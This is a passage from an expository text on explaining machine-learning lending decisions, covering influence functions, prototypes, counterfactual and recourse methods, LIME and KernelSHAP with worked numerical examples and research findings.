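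The class depends on these scores, so the explanation is faithful up to a point. But people will assume that the network measures similarity the way they do. Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets to recognise birds, then added imperceptible noise to pictures that the networks classified correctly. In one picture, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head before the change and its stomach afterwards, with an even higher score. The network still predicted the right species.

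That noise was a deliberate attack, but ordinary image compression also affected the match scores. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of half the species, as might happen if the images came from different sources. Compressed test pictures of those species then matched their prototypes well, but uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person, scored much lower. The networks had partly learned to recognise the marks that compression leaves, which a user can't tell from a display of two similar patches of bird.

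Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They worry most about medical images, because a doctor might not notice an absurd match between two patches of tissue, whereas a match between a head and a stomach is obviously absurd.

### The influence formula

The direct way to measure a record's influence is to delete it, retrain the network and compare the results. Doing this for each of 45,000 borrowers takes 45,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics that needs only the finished model.

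Training looks for the parameters θ (the weights and biases) with the lowest average loss over the n training examples, where the loss L measures the error on one example. At the lowest point, the slopes of the individual losses add up to zero. Giving one example z a little extra weight ε adds ε times its slope, ∇L(z), to the sum, and the parameters move until the sum is zero again. The more sharply the average loss curves, the less they have to move. This curvature is described by a table of numbers called the Hessian, H. The parameters therefore change by about −H⁻¹∇L(z) · ε, and removing z means setting ε to −1/n.

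The last step is to multiply this change by the slope of the loss on the case that needs explaining:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The influence I of a training example z is the rate at which the loss on the test case changes as z gains weight. Removing z from a training set of n examples changes that loss by about −I/n. A bank that wants to explain a score can use the rate at which the score changes instead of the loss.

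Similarity affects the result of the formula because two similar examples often pull the parameters in related directions. But examples that the model fits badly have steeper slopes and so more influence, and H⁻¹ accounts for how much a change in the parameters would raise the loss on the other examples. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and some 7s in the training data made the model less confident that a test image was a 7. In a network that tells dogs from fish, some of the most helpful training images for recognising one fish were pictures of dogs.

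### When the formula underestimates

A three-point example shows how far off the formula can be. Fitting y = θx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) by least squares gives:

θ = (1·1 + 2·2 + 3·6) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 23/14 ≈ 1.64

The line misses the third point by 6 − 3 × 23/14 = 15/14. The influence formula multiplies this error by the point's x-value, 3, and divides by the total curvature, 14. It predicts that removing the point lowers θ by 45/196, or about 0.23. But the other two points lie exactly on y = x, so θ actually falls to 1, a drop of 0.64.

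The formula uses the curvature with all three points in place. The third point supplies 9 of the 14, and without it only 5 is left to resist the change. Dividing by 5 instead of 14 gives the true drop. Statisticians call the point's share of the curvature, 9/14, its leverage, and the estimate can be corrected with it:

0.23 / (1 − 9/14) = 0.64

(The true drop is also 9/14, by coincidence.) Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that this correction is exact for any linear regression.

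| Point removed | Predicted change in θ | True change in θ | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.05 | +0.05 | 1/14 |
| (2, 2) | +0.18 | +0.26 | 4/14 |
| (3, 6) | −0.23 | −0.64 | 9/14 |

The formula ranks the points correctly here but understates the differences between them. The third point's estimated influence is 1.25 times the second's, but its actual influence is 2.5 times the second's. Hu and colleagues show that the formula can also get the order wrong, failing to rank the most influential point first because that point has high leverage.

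They also show that adding up the influences of individual records can give the wrong influence for a group. If a dataset contains two identical records, each with a leverage of 0.4, removing both changes the model six times as much as removing one. A bank that checked its records one at a time could conclude that neither mattered much.

In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) applied the same kind of correction to logistic regression. They removed 0.1 to 5 per cent of the training data from five datasets of images, emails and sounds. The ordinary formula usually underestimated the effect, while the corrected one came close to the results of retraining. The underestimate was worse when the model had many parameters relative to the number of examples, as deep networks usually do.

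### Influence in deep networks

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Deep networks generally satisfy neither condition. Their Hessian is also far too big to invert, since a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Software approximates the calculation and adds a constant, called damping, to keep it stable.

Koh and Liang still got a promising result for a small image network with 2,616 parameters. Predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match.

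Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks. For the handwritten-digit test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.95 for the small network and 0.24 for ResNet-50. The correlation also depended on whether they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For a tiny network that classified irises, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it.

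On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. This is weaker evidence against the formula than it seems, because the retraining was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more rounds without removing any photographs, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679, and a change of that size could easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph.

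Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the estimates measure if they don't match retraining. They removed examples one at a time from the training data of networks that recognise digits. They then compared the estimates with the results of retraining the network from scratch, continuing training from the finished weights, and adjusting the finished network to do worse on the removed example while keeping its weights and other predictions nearly the same. They call the result of that adjustment the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

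| Network | Rank correlation with retraining from scratch | With continued training | With the PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They removed only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures are rough, but the pattern is clear. The estimates show which training examples the finished network is sensitive to, and Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough to find mislabelled data. The estimates don't entitle a bank to tell someone, "Without this record, we would have approved your loan", because that is a claim about what a retrained network would decide.

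Researchers who apply influence functions to language models generally accept the narrower reading. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the PBRF for this reason. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces a model's grammatical preferences to training sentences, interprets its scores as how the finished model would respond if a sentence were given more weight.

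### Representer points, TracIn and TRAK

Other methods avoid the full Hessian. Representer points, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2018, use only the network's last layer. If training has settled and includes weight decay on that layer, the output for a new case is exactly a sum over the training examples:

f(x_test) = Σ α_i · (h_i · h_test)

The product h_i · h_test measures how similar training example i and the test case are in the network's internal representation. The factor α_i grows with the slope of the loss on example i, so it is near zero for an example that the network fits well. A training example that closely resembles the test case can therefore contribute almost nothing to the prediction. The method treats the earlier layers as fixed, so it does not measure how a training example shaped the representation.

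TracIn follows the training process. It uses checkpoints, copies of the network that engineers save during training. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes the score as a sum over those checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z_test) = Σ_k η_k ∇L(z, θ_k) · ∇L(z_test, θ_k)

A training step on z moves the weights against the slope of z's loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. If the test case's loss slopes the same way, the step reduces that loss too. In the three-point example, suppose training starts at θ = 0 and the test case has x = 2 and a correct answer of 2. At first, the point (3, 6) helps, because it pulls θ up towards 1, the value that fits the test case. By the end, when θ is 1.64, the same point hurts, because it holds θ too high. TracIn adds up these helpful and harmful effects over training, whereas the influence formula describes only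 the effect at the end.

TRAK, from Sung Min Park and colleagues (2023), uses random projection to shrink each example's gradient to a much shorter list of numbers, then treats the network as a linear model of these lists. It averages the results over several trained networks or checkpoints. The method is practical for large datasets, but its accuracy depends on how well the linear model approximates the network.

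### Near-exact methods and their cost

Researchers now usually test these methods with the linear datamodeling score. They remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model each time, and calculate the rank correlation between the outputs the method predicted and the actual outputs. A score of 1 means the ranking was perfect, and 0 means it was no better than chance.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reached scores close to 1 by tracing the effect of every example back through the entire training run. The method first fixes everything random, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the same data always produce the same network. With 1 per cent of the data removed, it scored 0.96 for an image network, where the older methods reached about 0.25. It scored 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, where the older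 methods did no better than guessing. Removing more data lowered the scores.

Explaining one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. For the image network, that was 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK was 20 to 100 times slower. But the computing TRAK needs hardly rises with the number of outputs, while a bank that used MAGIC on 1,000 refusals would need as much computing as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computing needed by tracing well-chosen mixtures of many outputs and estimating the individual influences from them. Their methods beat the existing alternatives on an image network and a language model with 92 million parameters.

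Language models remain difficult to analyse over a long training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of an 86-million-parameter model, MAGIC's numbers grew until 45 per cent of the scores overflowed. Capping the numbers stopped the overflow, but agreement with retraining was only 0.17 and 0.22, which could easily be chance. Over stretches of 100 training steps in a larger model, agreement was 0.86 to 0.99. Methods that don't trace the run step by step can also score poorly on language models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a best score of 0.11 for fine-tuning a 14-million-parameter model. However, that test used random halves of the data, which is harder than removing 1 per cent.

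Even an accurate ranking may apply to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of individual blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Patterns for whole categories of text did carry over. Deleting the worked examples left the model unable to solve any of 200 test problems, while it solved 148 after a random deletion of the same size. (The test problems had the same format as the worked examples, which explains part of the difference.)

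If lending networks behave in the same way, "this borrower's record lowered your score" might be true of the bank's current network but not of an equally good one trained tomorrow. A statement about all loans from a certain region or year would probably hold more often after retraining. A bank can check either statement, because lending networks are often small enough to retrain many times, with and without the records in question.

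*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes language model benchmarks that score data attribution methods on finding training documents known to support a fact. A document can state a fact without being the reason the model learned it, especially if thousands of others state it too, so a good score is only indirect evidence about influence.

### What an affected person learns from past cases

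Similar cases help a refused applicant most when they reveal inconsistency. An applicant who learns that the lender approved someone with nearly the same figures has grounds to ask why the decisions differed. But the lender usually chooses which cases to show, and among thousands of past borrowers it can find a few that make almost any decision look reasonable. Applicants should at least know how the lender measured similarity and whether it showed the closest cases or picked which ones to show.

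Influence is better for finding faults in the data. Koh and Liang showed this with a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 children from the training data, which left only four, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many other children. Its coefficients didn't reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data had influence scores 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest. A parent who knew that the prediction rested on four children would have a strong reason to contest it.

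That example used a logistic regression, where the formula works well, and the researchers had created the fault themselves. In a large, balanced dataset, a single record rarely makes much difference, so there may be no small set of records that explains a decision. Influence also doesn't help applicants with recourse, since they can't change other people's records.

A list of influential records also doesn't show whether the training data were suitable. McDermid and colleagues want the people who chose and prepared the data to explain those choices, for example by showing that the data are balanced in gender or race. For the hospital model, someone would have to explain why it was acceptable to make predictions about children when the training data included four children.

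### Other people's records

Showing an applicant a past borrower's file discloses that borrower's income, debts and perhaps default. Removing the name may not be enough, because in a small town "dentist, aged 47, three children, defaulted in 2023" could identify one person. Under the GDPR, information about an identifiable person is personal data, so the lender needs a legal basis to disclose it. If the lender withholds records for this reason, a data protection authority or court has to decide what the applicant may see, as it does with trade secrets.

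The privacy risk depends on the method. Prototypes are typical cases, so they are often harder to recognise, although ProtoPNet still displays part of a real image, which could be a patient's scan. Criticisms are unusual by design, and influence functions also tend to pick out unusual people, because examples that the model fits badly have more influence. Unusual records are often the easiest to identify. Naming an influential person, even without other details, reveals that they were in the training data, and so perhaps that they once borrowed from this bank.

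A lender can lower the privacy risk by describing groups, for instance by saying that 31 of the 50 most similar borrowers repaid. The applicant then can't check individual cases for inconsistency, but a regulator or court could do so in confidence. The lender can also avoid disclosing real records by constructing a hypothetical case, as counterfactual explanations do.

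## What would have had to be different for another decision?

Software produces a counterfactual explanation by changing the applicant's figures until the network approves the loan. The explanation is the change that was needed, for example "With €10,000 less debt, you would have got the loan." The CJEU thought that roughly this kind of statement could be enough for CK.

The idea became popular after Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as an explanation that a company could give without describing how its model works. They define a counterfactual as a statement that the score would have been different if certain variables had taken specific other values "and all other variables had remained constant". Holding the other variables constant is harmless in some uses but causes a lot of trouble in others.

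### Searching for an approval

Training adjusts a network's weights while the data stay fixed. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input:

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant, x′ is the altered applicant, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d measures distance. The first term penalises missing the target score, and the second penalises moving far from the applicant's real figures. The software solves for x′ with a small λ, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to y′.

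For the applicant at (3, 2), the target score is 2. If d is the squared distance, λ = 1 gives about €3,300 more income and €3,300 less debt, for a score of 1.67. With λ = 100, the two changes are €4,975 each and the score is 1.995, so the bank would still refuse the application. The software therefore has to round each change up to €5,000 and run the altered figures through the network to check that the score reaches 2.

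After that check, the statement is true of the network. It needs no baseline and involves no approximation. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, see this as the main advantage over methods that explain a network through a simpler model.

The search can fail, though. In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) tested 27 methods on up to 50 people per setting. The 2017 method found a working counterfactual for everyone when the model was linear. With a small neural network, it succeeded for 70 per cent of people in a credit dataset and 74 per cent in a dataset about reoffending. Several other methods reached 100 per cent on the same networks, so the 2017 method had missed counterfactuals that existed. A lender can detect this kind of failure, because the altered application still gets refused.

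### Which change is the smallest?

Our applicant would exactly reach the threshold with €10,000 more income, €10,000 less debt, or €5,000 of each. Which change is closest depends on how the software measures distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap between a person's value and the median, and then adding up the results. The last two columns use made-up MADs for two banks with different customers.

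| Change | Straight-line distance | Plain sum of changes | MAD of €20,000 for income, €10,000 for debt | MAD of €10,000 for income, €20,000 for debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 more income | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| €10,000 less debt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| €5,000 of each | 0.71 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Straight-line distance favours the mixture, and the plain sum produces a tie. With the weighted sum, one bank would tell the applicant to earn more and the other to pay off debt, even if both used the same network.

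The weighting treats a feature as easy to change if it varies a lot between people, but wide variation in incomes doesn't make it easier for a particular person to get a raise. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call such scaling somewhat arbitrary, since one lender's data might equate a year in the same job with $5,000 of income and a competitor's with $10,000. They would prefer to measure the money, time or effort a change requires of the applicant, but this differs from person to person and the lender rarely knows it.

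Different distance measures can give very different answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race. They asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3, the unscaled squared distance gave a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. The MAD-weighted sum left the grade average unchanged and raised the test score to 34.9.

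### Several realistic options

DiCE, the method that Mothilal and colleagues introduced, looks for k counterfactuals c₁ to c_k at once, so that the applicant can choose. It minimises:

(1/k) Σ loss(f(c_i), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(c_i, x) − λ₂ · det(K), where K_ij = 1/(1 + dist(c_i, c_j))

The loss is zero once the score is safely past the threshold, so minimising it doesn't push the score further. The determinant det(K) measures how different the options are. For two counterfactuals, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + dist)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. DiCE calculates dist by averaging the weighted differences over the features. If the MAD is €10,000 for both income and debt, the pair "€10,000 more income" and "€10,000 less debt" scores 0.75. If the second option is "€9,000 more income and €1,000 less debt", the pair scores only 0.17 because the options are nearly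 the same.

The user can also set limits, such as a maximum income, or list the features that may change. After generating the counterfactuals, DiCE edits them so that they change fewer features, which keeps the advice short. It treats categories more crudely, because any change of category has a distance of 1 by default, even though getting a university degree takes more effort than most other changes.

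A counterfactual should also describe an applicant who could exist. For pictures, the nearest counterfactual is usually the same picture with imperceptible noise, which changes the network's decision without helping to explain it. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that searching for a counterfactual is essentially the same as searching for such noise. Later methods therefore look only for inputs that resemble the training data. Some search within a compressed representation learned from those data, and others start from real people who got the decision the applicant wants.

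These aims conflict. In the credit test by Ahmed and colleagues, the model used 20 features. The CoGS method changed 1.3 of them on average for the neural network. The ROAR method, which is designed to give advice that still holds if the model changes, altered all 20.

### No guarantee of the smallest change

Even with an agreed distance, finding the closest counterfactual can be extremely hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) recounts an early result that finding the smallest set of features that would have to change is quick for a decision tree but NP-hard for a neural network. No known algorithm can solve every case of the neural network problem without the computing time growing extremely fast as the network grows. A fast algorithm would exist only if P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

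Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, prove that accepting a nearly optimal answer, a common way to deal with hard problems, doesn't help in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best possible value of the 2017 formula. The proof turns logic puzzles known to be hard into networks, and networks with one hidden layer and yes-or-no inputs are enough.

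A lending network is unlikely to encode a logic puzzle, and the proof doesn't cover continuous inputs such as income. For the example bank, we could find the closest approval by checking four regions. Artelt and colleagues suggest settling for reasonable counterfactuals instead of optimal ones. But a lender that uses a large network should be careful with its wording, because it can easily check that a change would have been enough but usually can't easily check that it was the smallest.

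### True, but not necessarily the reason

An applicant who earns €39,000 and owes €80,000 gets a score of 0 from the example bank. Almost anyone would say that the problem is the debt, which is more than twice their income. Without it, they would score 3.9. The bank also lends to everybody who earns €50,000 or more, so the smallest change that would get the loan approved is €11,000 more income with the same debt. On their present income, the applicant would have to pay off €61,000. The explanation "You needed €11,000 more income" is therefore true and useful, but misleading about what was wrong with the application.

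A letter under Regulation B would probably give the other reason, debt, as the main one, because this applicant earns more than the average of people who just passed in the earlier example but owes €70,000 more. Barocas and colleagues argue that the two kinds of explanation serve different purposes. A counterfactual points to near misses that the applicant might fix, and can leave out the features that counted most against them.

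It can also hide features that nobody can change. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for Black students included being white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The same network's counterfactuals for white students didn't change race. So a counterfactual that doesn't mention race isn't evidence that race played no part. Software that gives advice will sensibly keep race fixed, but this removes the evidence of its influence from everyone's counterfactuals. Applicants may then conclude that the decision depended only on things they could change, when it didn't. A strange counterfactual also doesn't prove that the applicant's own decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues show that the error it reveals may affect only similar cases.

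### Changing one figure changes others

Barocas and colleagues object that people can't change their features one at a time. Their example is a lender that looks at income and time in the current job. With made-up numbers, suppose the score is income in units of €10,000 plus 0.2 for each year in the job, and the lender requires a score of 4. An applicant with €32,000 and three years scores 3.8, so the counterfactual is €2,000 more income.

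The applicant finds a new job that pays €36,000. This resets the years in the job to zero, and the score falls to 3.6. If the applicant had stayed in the old job another six months, a raise of only €1,000 would have been enough. The original explanation was correct, but it contained no warning against changing jobs and didn't even mention that time in the job counted.

The applicant could also follow the advice too far. A network might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have stayed for five or more, so someone who is told to stay longer and stays for five years would be refused again. Lenders can prevent this by training a monotone model, in which increasing a feature always counts in the same direction. Artelt and colleagues also list monotone models among those for which the search is easy.

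Since there are usually many true counterfactuals, the lender has to choose which ones to give. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender could choose advice that leads to a high-interest loan because that loan earns it the most. Offering several options gives the applicant some of this power, but a lender that offers enough of them reveals its model. The lender could also choose more suitable advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but most people would rather not share this information with their bank.

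Wachter and colleagues left these dependencies out deliberately. They argue that causal models are difficult to build and explain, and that one purpose of a counterfactual is to help people find errors in their data. Errors can reasonably be treated as independent. If the bank's file still contains a €10,000 loan that our applicant has repaid, correcting it changes nothing else in the file, so it is right to assume here that everything else stays the same. But I think the objection holds for advice about what to do next, and the researchers who developed recourse methods have largely accepted it.

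### A better score or a better borrower

Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues argue, as summarised in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), that counterfactuals show people what they need to achieve but not how to achieve it. Causal recourse recommends actions instead. It predicts all the effects of an action using a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on others. For the job-changer, the model would include the loss of three years' seniority. According to *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), advice that ignores such links can take more effort to follow, require more changes and fail more often.

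An action can raise the score without making the applicant more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts. Our applicant could pay off €10,000 of debt from savings, or with a private loan from a cousin that the bank doesn't know about. Either would bring the recorded debt down to €10,000, but with the loan the applicant would still owe as much as before.

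König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, distinguish three goals:

| Method | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The closest input that the model accepts |
| Causal recourse | The cheapest action after which the model will probably accept the person |
| Improvement-focused recourse | The cheapest action after which the person will probably be qualified |

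The difference matters to applicants as well as lenders. If many people follow advice that improves only their scores, the feature stops predicting who is qualified. The next version of the model will give it less weight, and people who followed the advice may be refused again.

König and colleagues simulated this with five artificial datasets and one based on real college grades. They refitted each model on data that included people who had followed the advice. On the college data, the acceptance rate among those people fell by nearly 80 per cent for both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, but didn't change for improvement-focused recourse. The size of the drop shouldn't be taken as typical, because the researchers deliberately made the useless actions easier than the useful ones. Improvement-focused advice also requires the lender to know what causes people to repay, which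 is much harder than predicting whether they will.

### Advice for a model that may be replaced

Models also change for reasons unrelated to the advice. The closest counterfactual lies right on the threshold, so a small change in the model can invalidate it. Suppose the bank retrains its network while our applicant is paying off €10,000, and the formula in this region becomes x1 − 1.1·x2. The new score is 3 − 1.1 = 1.9, and the bank refuses again. Paying off €11,000 would have been enough under both versions.

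Robust recourse builds in such a margin. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) looks for the change that does best under the least favourable of several similarly accurate models. One test used 24 linear models of German credit data and limited the total change to 2, measured in standard deviations. Within that limit, on average 92.5 per cent of applicants could win approval from a single model, but only 57.2 per cent could win approval from all 24 with the same change. With 24 neural networks, the figure was somewhere between 46 and 67 per cent, because the solver couldn't resolve every case. Raising the limit to 5 brought success to almost 100 per cent for both kinds of model, but some applicants would have to change much more.

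Advice that works for every model on a list may still fail for a model that is not on it. For every applicant in the Give Me Some Credit data, Jabbari found changes that all 24 linear models accepted, but 50 new models never all accepted them. *ElliCE* (2026) gives advice meant to work for a whole range of similar models instead of a list, and all 50 new models accepted its advice for 99 per cent of applicants. On the German data, with the limit at 5, Jabbari's method did better, with 99 per cent against 27 per cent for ElliCE. This test is stricter than any applicant faces, since the bank will use only one model.

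Ahmed and colleagues ran a test closer to that situation. They computed advice for a neural network trained on one version of the German data and checked whether it still worked on a network trained on another version. Among seven methods designed for robustness, the share of advice that still worked ranged from 34 to 100 per cent. LARR, the method that scored 100 per cent, had failed for every person when they tried it on a neural network for the reoffending data.

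A lender could avoid the problem by approving any applicant who makes the recommended changes, even if the model has changed in the meantime. Barocas and colleagues cite a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise to do this. This would move the risk of a model change from the applicant to the lender, which decides when to retrain and can put a time limit on the offer. It would also give the lender a reason to recommend only changes that make people more likely to repay.

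## How do surrogate models work, and what do they leave out?

To build a surrogate model, the software collects the network's outputs for many altered applications, including ones the network refuses, and fits a simpler model to those outputs. A counterfactual search, by contrast, ends with one altered application that the network approves.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known local surrogate, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The software makes altered copies of the input, runs them through the network, and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. It then fits a simple model g to the network's outputs f:

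min over g: Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the original x and the copy z, and the width σ controls how quickly the weights fall as D grows. The penalty Ω keeps g simple, for example by allowing only ten features. The list z′ describes the copy in terms people understand, such as which words of a text remain. The surrogate can therefore use words even if the network works with embeddings.

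LIME is good at exposing gross errors. One classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten words for any one product review. On average, the explanations included over 90 per cent of the words the model used. This shows that LIME can find the right features, but not that it gives them the right weights.

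### Two fits for one applicant

Suppose LIME makes four copies of the refused applicant at (3, 2), each with one figure €10,000 higher or lower. The example bank's network gives 0 for (2, 2), 2 for (4, 2), 2 for (3, 1) and 0 for (3, 3). These scores and the applicant's own score of 1 exactly fit the surrogate g = x1 − x2, which is also the network's formula in this region. The surrogate correctly implies that the applicant needs €10,000 more income.

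If the copies differ by €20,000 and all five applications have equal weight, the best linear fit is g = 1.25·x1 − 0.75·x2 − 0.45.

| Application | Network's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 1 | 1.8 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | −0.7 |
| (5, 2) | 5 | 4.3 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3.3 |
| (3, 4) | 0 | 0.3 |

By the usual measures, this is a good surrogate. Its R², the share of the variance in the network's scores that it accounts for, is about 0.90, and it makes the same decision as the network in all five cases. But it gives the applicant a score of 1.8 instead of the network's 1, so €1,600 more income would seem to be enough (0.16 × 1.25 = 0.2). The bank would still refuse the application at that income, which shows that a surrogate with high average fidelity can give an individual applicant bad advice.

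A lender can catch the wrong score by running the applicant through both models, but wrong slopes are harder to notice. If LIME gives nearly all the weight to the applicant and very little to the four distant copies, the surrogate's score at (3, 2) is correct, at 1. The slopes remain 1.25 and −0.75, because only the distant copies contain information about them. According to the surrogate, €8,000 more income would then be enough. The lender should therefore test any advice on the network before giving it to the applicant.

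### How the settings change the explanation

In a real run, the copies lie at many different distances. If LIME uses all nine applications from the two fits, the width alone changes the result:

| Width σ | Slope for income | Slope for debt | Extra income that seems to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 1.04 | −0.96 | €9,300 |
| €30,000 | 1.19 | −0.81 | €5,400 |
| Unlimited (equal weights) | 1.20 | −0.80 | €4,600 |

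Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, found no principled rule for choosing the width. They applied LIME to the formula 10·x1 − 10·x2, in which both features matter equally. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, and at 0.53 the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

This happened because LIME's version for tabular data normally sorts each feature into bins, usually four with equal numbers of people. For each feature, the surrogate's input records only whether a copy falls into the same bin as the applicant. Its coefficients therefore depend on the bins as well as on the network.

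The same researchers' *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that, for one linear model and an example in the middle of the data, using five bins instead of four brought every coefficient close to zero. Two people in the same bins also get the same explanation, apart from random variation. Suppose one bin covers incomes from €25,000 to €40,000 and another covers debts from €10,000 to €25,000. An applicant at (3.9, 1.2) scores 2.7 and gets the loan, but LIME would explain that approval and our applicant's refusal with the same coefficients.

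With bins, a very narrow width doesn't make the explanation more accurate. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, got coefficients of zero for every feature at a width of 0.1, where a copy that differs from the original by a single bin has a weight of e⁻⁵⁰. Practically only copies in the original's own bins count, so the surrogate has nothing to compare them with. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. Their modified method, s-LIME, is meant to combine a narrow focus with high fidelity. Users can also switch the bins off, and *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME then recovers the coefficients of a linear model if it makes enough copies.

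LIME also makes its copies at random, so two runs can give different explanations. In Garreau and von Luxburg's theory, the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so four times as many copies halve it. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) ran LIME 100 times on the same document, with 5,000 copies each time, and could predict the values around which the coefficients varied. Narrow widths need far more copies, because most copies then have almost no weight. Even with unlimited copies, the result depends on the width and the bins.

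### Copies that no real applicant resembles

LIME's version for tables draws each feature separately and ignores correlations. It can generate an example of a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job, so it has the same problem of arbitrary outputs as some versions of SHAP.

A dishonest lender could exploit this. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated how, with a model that discriminated by race on data that looked real but used a harmless feature on data that looked like LIME's copies, so LIME reported the harmless feature.

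Drawing more realistic copies makes the trick harder, but it requires a good model of the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also proposes a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish attributions, so that readers can see the assumptions behind them, including how the software drew its samples. The paper cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

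### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, uses the same kind of regression as LIME. A feature that is "present" has the applicant's value, and an "absent" one has the baseline value. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if a combination with s of the M features present gets this weight:

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

C(M, s) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are present, so the surrogate must match the network exactly for the baseline and the applicant.

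For our applicant and a baseline of (0, 0), the network gives 0 with neither figure present, 3 with income alone, 0 with debt alone and 1 with both. The two coefficients must therefore add up to 1. Income alone and debt alone each have a weight of ½, so KernelSHAP minimises:

½ · (φ_income − 3)² + ½ · (φ_debt − 0)²

The solution is 2 for income and −1 for debt, the same as the Shapley values calculated earlier.

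LIME's weights favour combinations close to the applicant. If each missing figure multiplies the weight by 0.5, the coefficients are 1.67 and −1.33, and the surrogate gives the applicant a score of 1.22 instead of 1. As this factor approaches zero, the coefficients approach 1 and −2, the result from occlusion. In this example, the three methods differ only in how they weight the same four scores.

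KernelSHAP matches the model's output for the applicant exactly, but that doesn't make its coefficients usable as advice. The surrogate only distinguishes between an income of €30,000 and zero, so a coefficient of 2 can't be used to reliably predict the effect of another €10,000.

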